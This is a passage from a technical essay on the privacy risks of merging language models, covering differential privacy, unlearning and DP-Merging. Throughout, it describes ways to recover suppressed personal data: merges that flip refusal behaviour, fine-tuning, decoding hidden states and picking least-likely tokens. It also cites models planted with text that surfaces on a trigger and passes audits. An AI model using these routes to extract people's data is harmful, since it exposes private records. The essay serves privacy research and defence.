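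An attack could still fail, because a procedure that isn't differentially private may reveal nothing that matters. Suppose the clinic publishes the exact number of notes in its file, 1,000. Without the line about Mirela Tansk it would be 999, so removing her line changes the probability of the outcome "1,000" from 1 to 0. No finite ε allows that unless δ is 1. But the count reveals nothing about her phone number. Whether the clinic's model has stored "0142" depends on the training run and can't be determined from the theorem.

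### A model with two weights

A toy model with two weights illustrates the fault. The first weight, z, stores the last four digits of Mirela Tansk's number, which are secret and equally likely to be any of 10,000 values. The second, r, is a refusal switch. When someone asks for the number, the model refuses if r is 1 and prints z if r is 0.

Let the base model be (0, 0) and the clinic's model (z, 1). The insurer, who knows nothing about z, contributes the model (0, −1). If both merging weights are 1, adding the two changes to the base gives

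(0, 0) + (z, 1) + (0, −1) = (z, 0)

The merge has flipped the switch and left the secret alone.

| | Clinic's model (z, 1) | Merged model (z, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about z in the weights | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Information about z in the answer | 0 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Success of an attacker who can only ask | 1 in 10,000 | 100% |
| Success of an attacker who has the weights | 100% | 100% |

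Suppose the clinic applies randomised response with 10,000 possible values to the secret before storing it. The stored value is z with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 9,999), and otherwise one of the other 9,999 values at random. Replacing z with a different number changes the probability of any stored value by a factor of at most e^ε. The switch is 1 whatever the data, so it adds no privacy loss.

The insurer contributes the same model as before, and the merge again flips the switch. The merged model now answers every request, but at ε = 2 it gives the right number only about 0.07% of the time. An attacker's best guess, even with the weights, is the stored value. At ε = 8 the number would be right about 23% of the time, so the protection depends on keeping ε small.

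Before the merge, both versions of the clinic's model refuse every request, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions. After the merge, one exposes the secret and the other exposes mostly noise.

A real network has no weight labelled "refusal", but *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) found that a single number accounted for much of the suppression of a feature in networks small enough to trace. Each network compressed an input with 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed the features. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while keeping the compression stage fixed. Afterwards, the output for B scored 0.505 at distinguishing inputs that contained B from inputs that did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring only the constant that the network adds when it calculates B's output raised the average score to 0.815.

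The restored networks recovered B only partially, detecting 35.5% of the inputs that contained it, with about 1% false alarms. Samanta and colleagues also tried a different change that made B's output much larger, but that output responded more strongly to inputs without B. A merged model that answers every request could likewise be making up the numbers, so researchers have to check its answers against the training data. The experiment concerned features of an input, not memorised records, and keeping the compression stage fixed guaranteed that its contents would survive. It shows how suppression can work, but not how often it works this way in language models.

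### What still holds without differential privacy

One part of the faulty argument survives. If nobody used the clinic's notes to choose the contributed model or the merging weights, the merged weights depend on the notes only through the source's weights. The data processing inequality then gives

I(notes; merged weights) ≤ I(notes; source weights)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a comparison with no ceiling. If the source's weights hold every phone number in the file, the merged weights may hold them all too.

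The same point follows without information theory, because anyone who holds the source model can merge the insurer's model with the clinic's and query the result. Every attack on the merged model is therefore also an attack on the source's weights, so the best attack on the source does at least as well as the best attack on the merged model.

Nobody can measure the best possible attack, though. Testing the clinic's model gives only the success rate of the attacks tried, which is a lower bound on what could be extracted from the weights. When an attacker recovers 0% of the addresses before a merge and 76% after it, the earlier test underestimated what the source's weights contained, because the merge did not create the missing information.

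This explains why Guo and colleagues could find leakage moving in both directions in the same merge of Llama 3.2, up with their own instruction and down with the text before each detail. The fall doesn't mean that the merged model had become safer, since their instruction still recovered 27.4% of the details. It would also be a mistake to report the source's leakage as 17.4%, the best result before the merge, because anybody with the source's weights could have made the same merge and reached 27.4%. (Some of that may still be guessing, helped by what the contributed model had learned from similar emails.)

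Guo and colleagues also tried four merging rules. TIES, which drops the smallest changes to the weights and averages only those that agree in sign, usually recovered the most personal data. Each rule gives a different lower bound on how much personal data the same source model contains, and an untested rule might give a higher one.

Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for an observer with limited means. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The usable information that X gives about Y is

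I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss the observer can achieve when predicting Y without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information.

The main example is an encrypted message. It contains the same information as its plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary reader can use only the plain text, so decryption increases the usable information. In the toy model, an attacker who can only ask questions has 0 bits of usable information about z before the merge and 13.3 bits after it. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, such gains don't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

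Differential privacy limits what any observer can learn from one person's data, so the clinic doesn't have to decide which observers to worry about. Without that limit, a merge can greatly increase what some observers can learn, even though it adds no information. In Lu and colleagues' set-up, merging exposed some of what the source's weights contained to people who could only ask questions.

### Why refusal is not a definition of privacy

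Could the clinic define privacy by what its model refuses to disclose? Kifer and Lin (2012), in *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility*, offer a way to test such proposals. They treat a privacy definition as a set of algorithms, namely those that a data holder trusts to turn sensitive data into something safe to release. They propose two axioms for any such set:

- **Transformation invariance.** If the set contains an algorithm M, it also contains any algorithm that runs M and then processes the output, provided that the processing doesn't use the sensitive data directly and its random choices are independent of the data and of M.
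- **Convexity.** If the set contains two algorithms, it also contains the algorithm that picks one of them at random, with fixed probabilities, and runs it.

Differential privacy satisfies both convexity and transformation invariance. The set of training procedures whose models always refuse requests for personal data satisfies convexity, because choosing at random between two such procedures still produces a model that refuses. But it violates transformation invariance, because the clinic's procedure belongs to the set, and following it with a merge that doesn't use the clinic's notes produces a model that answers such requests.

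Kifer and Lin describe the same problem with encryption. If a privacy definition allows an algorithm that encrypts a database, it must also allow one that encrypts the database and then decrypts it, which amounts to publishing the original. They conclude that a definition that rules out publishing the raw data must also rule out encryption. For a model trained to refuse, merging in the contributed model is the equivalent of decryption. But decryption requires a key that is hard to find, while Lu and colleagues' attacker needed only the base model and people's names.

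One way to repair an inconsistent privacy definition is to expand the set of algorithms it allows until the set satisfies the axioms. *A Framework for Extracting Semantic Guarantees from Privacy* (2012) calls the smallest such set the definition's consistent normal form. If privacy is defined as refusal, the expanded set would include training the clinic's model and then merging it so that it recites phone numbers, which is what the clinic wants to prevent.

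The alternative is to exclude every procedure whose output somebody could process into a disclosure. In the toy model, this would exclude the procedure that stores z itself, but the one that stores a noisy value could stay if the clinic accepted a small risk. This is now a condition on what the weights contain, regardless of the model's refusals. According to Kifer and Lin, most existing privacy definitions that satisfy their axioms are variations of differential privacy.

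Blanc and colleagues build a similar condition into their axioms. They rule out any procedure whose output would let an adversary reconstruct, on average, at least 90% of a dataset whose records were too unpredictable to guess. The condition covers anything the adversary can compute from the output, so a model that had memorised its whole training file in recoverable form would fail even if it refused every question.

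### Does the data survive the training?

The toy model keeps z intact because its definition separates refusal from storage. In a real model, refusal training changes many weights and might erase some of the stored data. Lu and colleagues' merges show that much of it can survive, since their attacker still recovered random strings that only the source had seen. Research on fine-tuning also suggests that stored data can survive further training.

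*The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that further fine-tuning could bring back personal data a model no longer disclosed. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model trained with human feedback, disclosed 699 of 1,000 Enron email addresses after fine-tuning. Smaller models had stopped disclosing the data after later training on unrelated text, but their internal representations of names and addresses had largely survived, except in the last layer.

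Many of the addresses in that test are easy to guess, because Enron built them from employees' names. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on addresses outside the company. Their largest GPT-2 model recovered 3.7% of these, compared with about 35% of Enron addresses overall. The 3.7% was still 20 to 30 times the rate before fine-tuning, but the gap makes the 35% figure look much less like a measure of memorization.

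In a note, Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal text memorised in earlier training, but warns that measurements of this can include false positives. Cooper criticises a study of copyrighted books for counting matches as short as five words and for using prompts that might reveal the answer. The usual standard is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phone number is too short to meet that standard, so research on PII needs another way to rule out guessing. Researchers can plant random secrets, as Lu and colleagues did, or run the same attack on a model that never saw the data.

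Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran the latter kind of control by applying the same update to two matched models, only one of which had ever trained on the target email addresses. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had seen the addresses and did not rise in the other. If the update had only taught the models to guess better, both should have improved. In related tests, recovery remained substantial even when the update included none of the target people or their addresses.

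Their results also suggest a limit, since recovery was much weaker when the link between a name and its detail was random, as it usually is for a phone number. The models were also small, with at most about 4 billion weights, and the exposed model was already disclosing 42% of the addresses. Lu and colleagues did recover random strings through merging, but from source models that had trained on the data eight times.

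Stronger evidence comes from unlearning, which, unlike refusal training, is meant to remove chosen data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that many studies have recovered supposedly forgotten information, sometimes just by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network can keep information that its answers don't reveal. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score for each possible token, and the tokens' probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose one number in the hidden state encodes the last digit of Mirela Tansk's phone number, and the last layer adds that number equally to every token's score. The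 differences stay the same, so the answer reveals nothing about the digit, even though it is still in the hidden state.

Two proven bounds make this precise. The information in the hidden state has a lower bound that depends on the earlier layers. The information in the answer has an upper bound that depends on how sensitive the last layer is to the relevant part of the hidden state. Training can therefore push the information in the answer to zero while the hidden state keeps as much as before. As in the toy model, the earlier layers store z and the last layer acts as the switch.

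The proof shows only that this can happen. To test whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders to read answers from the hidden states of unlearned models. In one example, the correct answer was 2005, the year of a party mentioned in a news article. After three different unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders read 2005 from an intermediate layer each time. The researchers found substantial leakage of this kind on three standard benchmarks. On the news benchmark, briefly fine-tuning the models on part of the forgotten data also restored much of the rest.

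### When training does remove data

None of this proves that alignment always leaves the stored data untouched. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of forgetting: a model may merely stop producing the information, hold a weakened version of it, or hold nothing attributable to the removed data. A round of training could achieve any of these, perhaps different ones for different records.

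There is good reason to expect some weakening. Direct preference optimisation lowers the probability of the rejected text, which for the clinic includes the digits "0142". It can do this by changing the same weights that store those digits. Szep and colleagues found that this method and one unlearning method balanced privacy and task performance more consistently than the other protections they tried. However, they judged leakage by the models' completions, so their results don't show whether names were erased or only suppressed.

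Samanta and colleagues found clearer signs of weakening when they let the compression stage change during training. Restoring the same single number now gave a score of 0.501, no better than chance. The score of a simple linear test on the four compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken feature B, because B interfered with them. However, more flexible tests could still detect traces of B.

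In language models, too, some methods do more than suppress the answers. Li and colleagues found that recovery weakened sharply after explicit unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed a method that targets the hidden states as well as the answers. After further fine-tuning on the news benchmark, 61% less verbatim text was recovered than with an earlier method built to resist such attacks, but recovery of facts was only 19% lower.

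The natural standard for complete removal is a model trained without the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by fine-tuning unlearned models on the forgotten data and measuring how quickly they regain it. Models unlearned with several common methods regained it rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining without the data.

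The clinic could test its refusal training in a similar way. It would plant 200 random phone numbers in its notes and train three models: one on these notes, one on these notes and then on refusals, and one on the notes without the planted numbers. It would then merge each with the same contributed model and ask for the numbers. If the merged models gave 60%, 55% and 0% of them, the refusal training would have removed very little. If they gave 60%, 1% and 0%, the training would have prevented that attack from recovering most of the numbers. Getting similar results with other merges and after further fine-tuning would be stronger evidence that the numbers had been removed.

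A good result would still be only a lower bound on what the weights contain. Che and colleagues built models with billions of weights that reproduced a planted text word for word after a particular prompt, while standard audits found nothing wrong. Lu and colleagues' results contain a less contrived example. When they merged Llama 2 13B, trained to refuse with KTO, by spherical interpolation, they recovered 54 of the 200 invented addresses. When they merged the same source model by adding the weighted changes instead, they recovered 79, so the refusal training had not erased at least 25 of the 146 addresses missed the first time.

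## Can privacy be added during or after the merge?

If the clinic already has a non-private model and would rather not retrain it, it could try several remedies during or after the merge. Some offer a privacy guarantee, others have reduced leakage in tests, and a few do neither.

### Averaging

Averaging might seem to hide the source model by blending it with another. But as section 1 showed, a contributor who receives the merged weights and knows the base and both merging weights can undo the merge. Let θ₀ be the base weights, θ_s the source, θ_c the contributed model and θ_m the merged model, with merging weights λ_s and λ_c. Solving the merging formula for the source gives

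θ_s = θ₀ + [θ_m − θ₀ − λ_c(θ_c − θ₀)] / λ_s

This works for any λ_s other than zero, so cutting the clinic's share from 0.8 to 0.01 hides nothing from this contributor. Each model is a function of the other, so the post-processing theorem applies in both directions, and releasing either one gives the same ε and δ. Averaging alone therefore adds no privacy. Liu and colleagues also warn against assuming that merging is private because it doesn't use the data directly, since the weights come from the data.

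With three or more parties, one contributor can recover only the combined change of the others. This hides who contributed what, but the contributor can still query the combination, which is itself a merged model. If all the parties except the clinic pool their knowledge, they can recover the clinic's model exactly.

Black-box access prevents the subtraction because the contributor never sees θ_m. But it only restricts the attacker, and Lu and colleagues' attack needed just queries.

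Rounding the merged weights makes the recovery inexact. If the clinic rounds to the nearest multiple of h, the recovered source weights are off by at most h/(2λ_s). In the first section's example, if the merged weight of 1.8 were rounded to 2, the insurer would calculate the clinic's weight as 2.25 instead of 2. Rounding may destroy some detail, but it is deterministic and one record can still push a weight across a rounding boundary, so it guarantees no finite ε.

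Trimming rules such as TIES discard some of the source's changes, so nobody can solve for all of them. But the surviving changes can still contain a phone number, and TIES usually leaked the most in Guo and colleagues' tests. Yin and colleagues say the non-linear steps in such rules also make the merged model's privacy hard to analyse.

Another merging rule, DARE, does use chance. It drops each change that fine-tuning made to a weight with a fixed probability and scales up the rest. Suppose that probability is 90%, and removing Mirela Tansk's line would alter 100 weights in an otherwise identical training run. The chance that DARE drops the changes to all 100 weights is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Otherwise at least one survives and shows whether her line was in the training data, so δ is at least 0.9999.

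Averaging can still reduce leakage in practice, partly because it weakens whatever the models don't share, as *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) also found. In *モデル合成に対するプライバシーリスク評価* (roughly, "Assessing the privacy risk of model merging"), Iwahana, Ito and colleagues (2024) tested a method that reorders one network's units to match another's before averaging. It made membership inference less successful for most training records, but some were still exposed to an attack designed for this kind of merge, as often happens with protections supported only by tests.

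### Mixing a private model with a non-private one

The clinic might have trained two models on the same notes, one with DP-SGD and a more accurate one without, and be willing to accept a somewhat weaker privacy guarantee to combine them. Yin and colleagues analyse two ways of combining such models.

The first is random selection, in which the clinic publishes one of its models at random, with fixed probabilities. At any ε, the δ of this procedure is at most the weighted average of the models' δ values. For example, a Gaussian procedure with μ = 0.5 has a δ of about 0.00001 at ε = 2, and one with μ = 1 has about 0.02. If the clinic publishes the second model with probability 1% and the first otherwise, the overall δ is at most about 0.0002.

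A non-private model makes this far worse. Suppose the clinic publishes it with probability π, and ordinary training produces exactly the weights w with Mirela Tansk's line and different weights without it. The private model has random noise in its weights, so its chance of matching w exactly is practically zero. For the outcome "the published weights are w", the definition of differential privacy then gives

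π ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

so δ is at least π, however large ε is. With 10,000 patients, δ should be far below 1 in 10,000, so the clinic could almost never publish the more accurate model. It would also have to make the random choice only once. If it chose afresh for each of 10,000 downloads, even a π of one in a million would give a 1% chance that somebody received the non-private model.

The second method is linear combination, which averages the models' weights. If the clinic knows only each model's ε and δ, it cannot in general guarantee more privacy for the average than for publishing every model. Yin and colleagues prove this with models that store their information in separate weights. If one model is (a, 0) and the other is (0, b), their average is (a/2, b/2), and doubling it reveals both a and b. If one of the averaged models is non-private, the guarantee for the average has no finite ε.

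Knowing more about the procedures can help. Consider a mean that moves by at most 1 when one record changes. The private estimate is this mean plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so μ, the largest shift divided by the noise, is 1. Now mix 80% of the private estimate with 20% of the exact mean:

0.8 × (mean + noise) + 0.2 × mean = mean + 0.8 × noise

One record can still move the result by 1, but the noise has shrunk to 0.8, so μ rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25. For a secret of four random digits in one record, section 3's limit on extraction rises from about 0.33% to 0.68%. This is still a real guarantee, with a modest loss of privacy in exchange for a more accurate answer. (Random selection with the same proportions would publish the exact mean a fifth of the time.) With only 10% of the private estimate, μ would be 10 and the limit would be useless.

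Even averaging two private estimates weakens privacy. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so μ is about 1.41, the same as for publishing both.

The calculation works only because one record's effect on the exact mean has a known limit. Nobody has a useful limit like this for ordinary neural-network training, where one record changes the weights and therefore every later gradient. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) describes controlling this effect as the main obstacle to providing its kind of guarantee for deep networks.

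Could a cleverer merging rule get round the problem? Yin and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 covers rules that use only the weights of two models and ignore how the clinic trained them. The models have guarantees ε₁ and ε₂, and the target ε′ lies between the two. If changing only the less private model can shift the probabilities of the merged result by more than a certain threshold, the rule misses the target for some pair of training procedures. When the less private model has no guarantee at all, the threshold approaches

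1 − e^(−ε′)(1 − δ′)

or about 63% at ε′ = 1. A merging rule with no randomness either ignores the less private model or changes its output with certainty for some change in that model, which is a shift of 100%. The proposition therefore rules out every such merge, except one that relies entirely on the more private input.

The proof uses a contrived but permitted pair of training procedures. The private one ignores the notes and always produces the same model, so its ε is zero. The non-private one produces model a if the notes include Mirela Tansk's line and model b if they don't. Because the private model has no noise to hide this difference, even a merge of 99% private model and 1% non-private model gives two different results, which reveal whether her line was in the notes.

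Random rules have one way out, which is to add enough noise to conceal the non-private model whatever its weights are.

### Adding noise to a finished model

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, describe the simplest version of this. The clinic shrinks the list of weights, if necessary, to a maximum length R, then adds Gaussian noise to every weight with variance

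σ² = 8R² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

Any two lists of length at most R are at most 2R apart, so this much noise hides the difference between any two models. The guarantee covers the whole training file at once, including repeated phone numbers, and holds however the clinic trained the model.

The required noise would overwhelm the weights. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7R, so the noise added to a single weight is typically several times the length (Euclidean norm) of the entire weight vector. For a billion weights, the total length of the noise is about 9.7 × √1,000,000,000, or roughly 300,000 times R. The clinic could shrink and add noise to only the changes from the public base model, which would make R smaller, but the noise would still exceed those changes by the same factor. Adding much less noise might keep the model useful and reduce leakage in tests, but this formula would no longer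 provide a guarantee.

Fine-tuning the non-private model with DP-SGD doesn't protect the earlier data either, because the new ε covers only what that stage adds. But noisy fine-tuning can protect the earlier data too if the noise is large enough to cover it, which is called certified unlearning. Suppose Mirela Tansk asks the clinic to delete her notes. Koloskova and colleagues would shrink the model's weights to length R, then fine-tune the model on everyone else's notes, clipping the gradients and adding noise at each step. The final model must be nearly indistinguishable, in the (ε, δ) sense, from one produced by applying the same steps to a model that never saw her notes.

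For T steps with learning rate γ and gradients clipped to length C, they prove that it is enough to use

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(R + CγT)² / (ε²T)

Take ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and suppose each clipped gradient can move the weights by at most R/1,000. With 1,000 steps, σ is about 0.64R per step, compared with 9.7R when the noise is added all at once. The total noise isn't smaller, but training on the remaining notes can correct some of the errors it causes along the way.

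This guarantee covers only the records that the clinic names, so it does not protect other patients. A copy of Mirela Tansk's number in her husband's notes would stay in the training data.

The method is also hard to scale. Koloskova and colleagues' main tests used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. The larger network needed 23 passes over the data to reach 50% accuracy in classifying images, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small vision transformer, and its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

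Dolgova and Stich also give a reason to doubt that a guarantee this broad can save much work. Under it, unlearning must give nearly indistinguishable results from any two starting models, including a trained model and a random one. If unlearning quickly produced a good model from the trained start, it would have to do nearly as well from the random start, so retraining from scratch would have been just as quick.

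To fix this, they add noise to one block of weights at a time and replace the worst-case distance between starting models with an estimate of the actual distance. In one test they removed all images of one class, and the model scored 83.4%, compared with 86.1% after full retraining. But the guarantee now depends on the estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs with and without some of the data. For a single deletion, retraining once would be easier for the clinic.

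### Unlearning without a guarantee

Most unlearning methods for language models offer no proof that the information is gone, and they have done poorly in tests on personal data. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then used unlearning methods to remove some of these details. After one method, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes by choosing the *least* likely letter or digit at each position.

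Some methods leave the weights unchanged and instead add instructions to the prompt or adjust the token probabilities as the model writes. Hu and colleagues point out that the original data remain in the model. These methods therefore don't protect a merged model, because merging combines only the weights and leaves out the instructions and adjustments.

Rounding a model's weights can also undo unlearning, at least for some kinds of knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that rounding each weight to four bits restored part of what models had unlearned through gradient-based methods. Hu and colleagues found that rounding recovered very little personal data, but their own attack recovered a great deal from similar models. A clinic that tested only rounding would have overestimated how well the data was protected.

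*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) compared 19 unlearning methods, mainly on Enron email addresses. Most changed the last layers but left the middle ones largely unchanged, so fine-tuning could recover the data. With the researchers' own two improvements, fine-tuning still recovered 32% and 30% of it. The paper also tested the realistic case in which the developer knows only some of the private records. Forgetting spread to other records, but mainly to those with similar gradients. Whether two people had emailed each other made no difference, so the clinic couldn't count on removing a whole family's details by unlearning one member's.

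Merging can itself be used for unlearning. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) used TIES to combine models that had unlearned too much with models that had unlearned too little. The membership inference score changed with the amount of trimming, so the trimming level is a setting to tune and test.

In their study of hospital discharge summaries, Szep and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with DP-SGD, an unlearning method called UnDial and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows averages over several runs for the 1-billion-weight model and single runs for the 8-billion-weight model. "Correct completions" are names that the model restored from the preceding text and the first character. "Names anywhere" counts every patient name that appeared in the model's completions when it was given only the preceding text.

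| Method | Task score (1B) | Correct completions (1B) | Names anywhere (1B) | Correct completions (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 1,562 | 48 |
| DP-SGD | 0.701 | 27 | 327 | 50 |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 29 | 1,631 | 51 |
| DPO | 0.721 | 31 | 1,343 | 3 |

A fifth method, meant to discourage memorisation during fine-tuning, backfired. In the method's one run with the smaller model, that model produced 6,841 correct completions, mostly repeats of 142 names.

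Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorisation by only about 40%. That probably understates the effect of DP-SGD on the smaller model. The base model already completed 25 names correctly before any fine-tuning, so the 27 completed after DP-SGD is close to what guessing alone would achieve. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 26 on the figure of 46 for ordinary fine-tuning.

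DPO's result on the larger model should worry anyone who plans a merge. The larger base model completed 83 names without having seen the summaries, and DPO reduced this number to 3. DPO must therefore have suppressed names that the model could have produced anyway, which suggests that it made the model less likely to write names in general, more than it removed particular ones. Merging can undo that kind of change, though Szep and colleagues didn't test any merges. Of the methods in the table, only DP-SGD comes with a guarantee, and the clinic has to use it during fine-tuning.

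### Controlling the answers, the contributors and the weights

Private prediction protects a model's answers without changing its weights. In one version, the clinic divides its patients into 100 groups and trains a separate model on each group's notes. The models vote on each token of an answer, and the clinic adds random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. If each patient's data appear in only one group, a patient can change at most one vote, so a little noise is enough.

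This gives a real guarantee, but each token weakens it. At ε = 0.01 per token, 1,000 tokens give a total ε of about 1.6 by the composition formula in section 2, and a busy chatbot would write that many in minutes. The clinic could merge the insurer's model into each of the 100 models before the vote if the insurer had not used the clinic's notes. But it could not release any of the weights, because all 100 models are non-private.

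An easier precaution is to vet contributed models. The clinic could plant random phone numbers in a test model, merge it with the insurer's model and check whether the merged model reveals them. This test would have detected the attacks described in section 5. It would miss a model that releases data only after a secret phrase, and it doesn't protect against a contributor who receives the merged weights. Guo and colleagues urge caution with unfamiliar models in the title of their paper. Vetting is a sensible form of that caution, but passing doesn't rule out leaks that the tests didn't check for.

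Another group of methods makes weights hard to merge. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) describes changing a model's weights so that it behaves as before but its weights are far from those of other models with the same base. For example, suppose a network uses two weights only through their product. Weights of 2 and 3 give 6, and so do −2 and −3. If the clinic releases the negative pair and somebody averages it with a model that has the positive pair, both weights become zero, and so does their product.

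Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Merge My Model!*, apply a more elaborate version of this to language models. In one merge, protecting the mathematics model cut the merged model's score on school maths problems from 62% to zero. The protected model on its own scored 57.9%, down from 58.8% before protection. They also argue that small approximation errors in their method act as noise that satisfies differential privacy. This is doubtful, because the weights fully determine the errors, and differential privacy requires randomness.

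These methods protect the skills in a developer's model from theft, and none of these papers tests whether they prevent the extraction of personal data. The protected model still holds whatever it memorised, and an attacker can query or fine-tune it directly. An attacker may also be able to remove the protection. *Model Unmerging* (2025) describes how someone with the base model can reverse an earlier method, and *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports an attack that recovers the original fine-tuned weights without knowing which defence the developer used. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) instead builds the obstacle to merging into fine-tuning, so that it also works for developers who release only small add-on matrices. None of these methods suits the clinic, which wants its model to merge well with the insurer's.

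### Starting again from a clean checkpoint

The clinic could instead go back to the base model, remove the personal data from its notes and fine-tune again. Koloskova and colleagues count retraining without the deleted data as perfect unlearning, with ε and δ both zero for those data. The clinic must start from a checkpoint saved before any training on the notes, because a model already trained on them would carry over what it had memorised. *LACUNA* (2026) also cites evidence that personal data a model has already memorised can help it memorise more later in training.

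How well this works depends on how much of the personal data the clinic finds. If its software catches 99% of 10,000 phone numbers, 100 remain in the notes, and ordinary training gives no privacy guarantee for them. Other identifying details are harder to find than phone numbers. A note about a battery worker with a rare illness may identify the patient even with every name and number removed. To cover what its software misses, the clinic would have to use DP-SGD when it retrains from the clean checkpoint. Every note would then have a privacy guarantee, and the merge would preserve it.

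## What does it cost to train privately and then merge?

If the clinic and the insurer both retrain with DP-SGD from a clean checkpoint, the post-processing theorem covers anything anyone later does using only their models. But it seems that private training makes each model less accurate, and that merging the private models then lowers accuracy a good deal more.

### One guarantee for several models

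Suppose first that nobody appears in both files. Each record then affects only one of the models, as section 2 explained, so the clinic's guarantee covers its patients and the insurer's covers its customers. Researchers call this parallel composition.

A single privacy guarantee for the merged model has to use the largest ε and the largest δ among the sources. These values don't grow with the number of models, so a merge of 50 models with ε = 2 still has ε = 2. If another contributor trained at ε = 20, the merged model's overall ε would rise to 20, but the clinic's patients would keep their ε of 2.

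If a person appears in several datasets, the ε values add up. If eight organisations each hold one record about the person and train with ε = 2, the total is 16, which gives almost no protection. The Gaussian form from section 3 gives a tighter bound because separate training runs use independent noise. If each run uses its whole dataset at every step, k models with the same μ have a combined value of μ√k. With μ = 0.5, the chance of guessing four random digits correctly in one try is at most about 1.1% for eight models, compared with 0.06% for one. Eight copies of the record in one dataset would multiply μ by eight and raise the limit to about 61%.

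### Why private models merge badly

Liu and colleagues privately fine-tuned an image model on each of eight classification tasks, such as reading road signs and recognising types of land from satellite photographs. At ε = 4, the separate models averaged 79.7% accuracy. Merging them by averaging their weights cut accuracy to 46.0%, and the best of six merging rules, TIES, reached 57.5%. A larger image model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 61.8% at best. The loss was smaller for the language model RoBERTa-Large, whose score fell from 80.6 to 74.7 at best on eight tasks such as spotting paraphrases.

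Merging also lowers the accuracy of non-private models, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much it would do so in their set-up. The nearest comparison is Ilharco and colleagues' merge of eight non-private image classifiers, which kept 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy. The private models, merged with the same method, kept about 68% of their accuracy. The training settings differed, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

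Liu and colleagues explain the problem by looking at how far merging moves each model. Let w be the weights of one private model, w_m the merged weights, and L the loss on that model's task. Training normally ends near a low point, where the slope is close to zero, so the rise in loss depends mainly on curvature:

L(w_m) − L(w) ≈ ½ h ‖w_m − w‖²

Here h is the curvature in the steepest direction, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. In the first section's example, the clinic's model was (2, 1), the insurer's was (1, 4) and the merged model was (1.8, 1.6). The merge moved the clinic's model by (−0.2, 0.6), a squared distance of 0.4. If h is 2, the clinic's loss rises by about 0.4. The insurer's model moved four times as far, so with the same curvature its loss rises by 6.4, 16 times as much.

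Differential privacy appears to increase both the curvature and the distance. Clipping and noise disturb training, which tends to end at weights around which the loss rises faster. Noise also changes weights that the task doesn't require changing, so private models drift further from the shared base. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness as the rise in loss after a small step uphill, and drift as the distance from the base relative to the length of the base's weight vector. In their image models, both increased as ε decreased.

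The approximation is a little optimistic for private models, since noise can leave a model on a slope. The paper's proven bound on the average rise in loss allows for this:

average rise ≤ average of [s‖Δ‖ + (β/2)‖Δ‖² + (M/6)‖Δ‖³]

where Δ is the distance each model moves, s limits the slope that remains after training, β is the greatest curvature on the way to the merged model, and M limits the error from ignoring higher-order terms.

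### Training models that merge better

The remedy, DP-Merging, changes the private training and leaves the merging rule alone. Each step runs as follows:

1. Compute a clipped, noisy gradient u at the current weights w.
2. Move a short distance ρ uphill, to w + ρu/‖u‖.
3. Compute a second clipped, noisy gradient v there, on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and replace it with w − η[v + 2a(w − w₀)], where w₀ is the base model, η is the learning rate and a sets the strength of the pull towards the base.

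In a narrow valley, the loss is steep a short way uphill, so v pushes the weights towards flatter ground. The last term limits drift. The second gradient roughly doubles the computation per step. It also uses the private data, so if each step used the whole dataset, keeping the same privacy guarantee would require about 41% more noise on each gradient (a factor of √2).

The table shows average scores after merging with TIES.

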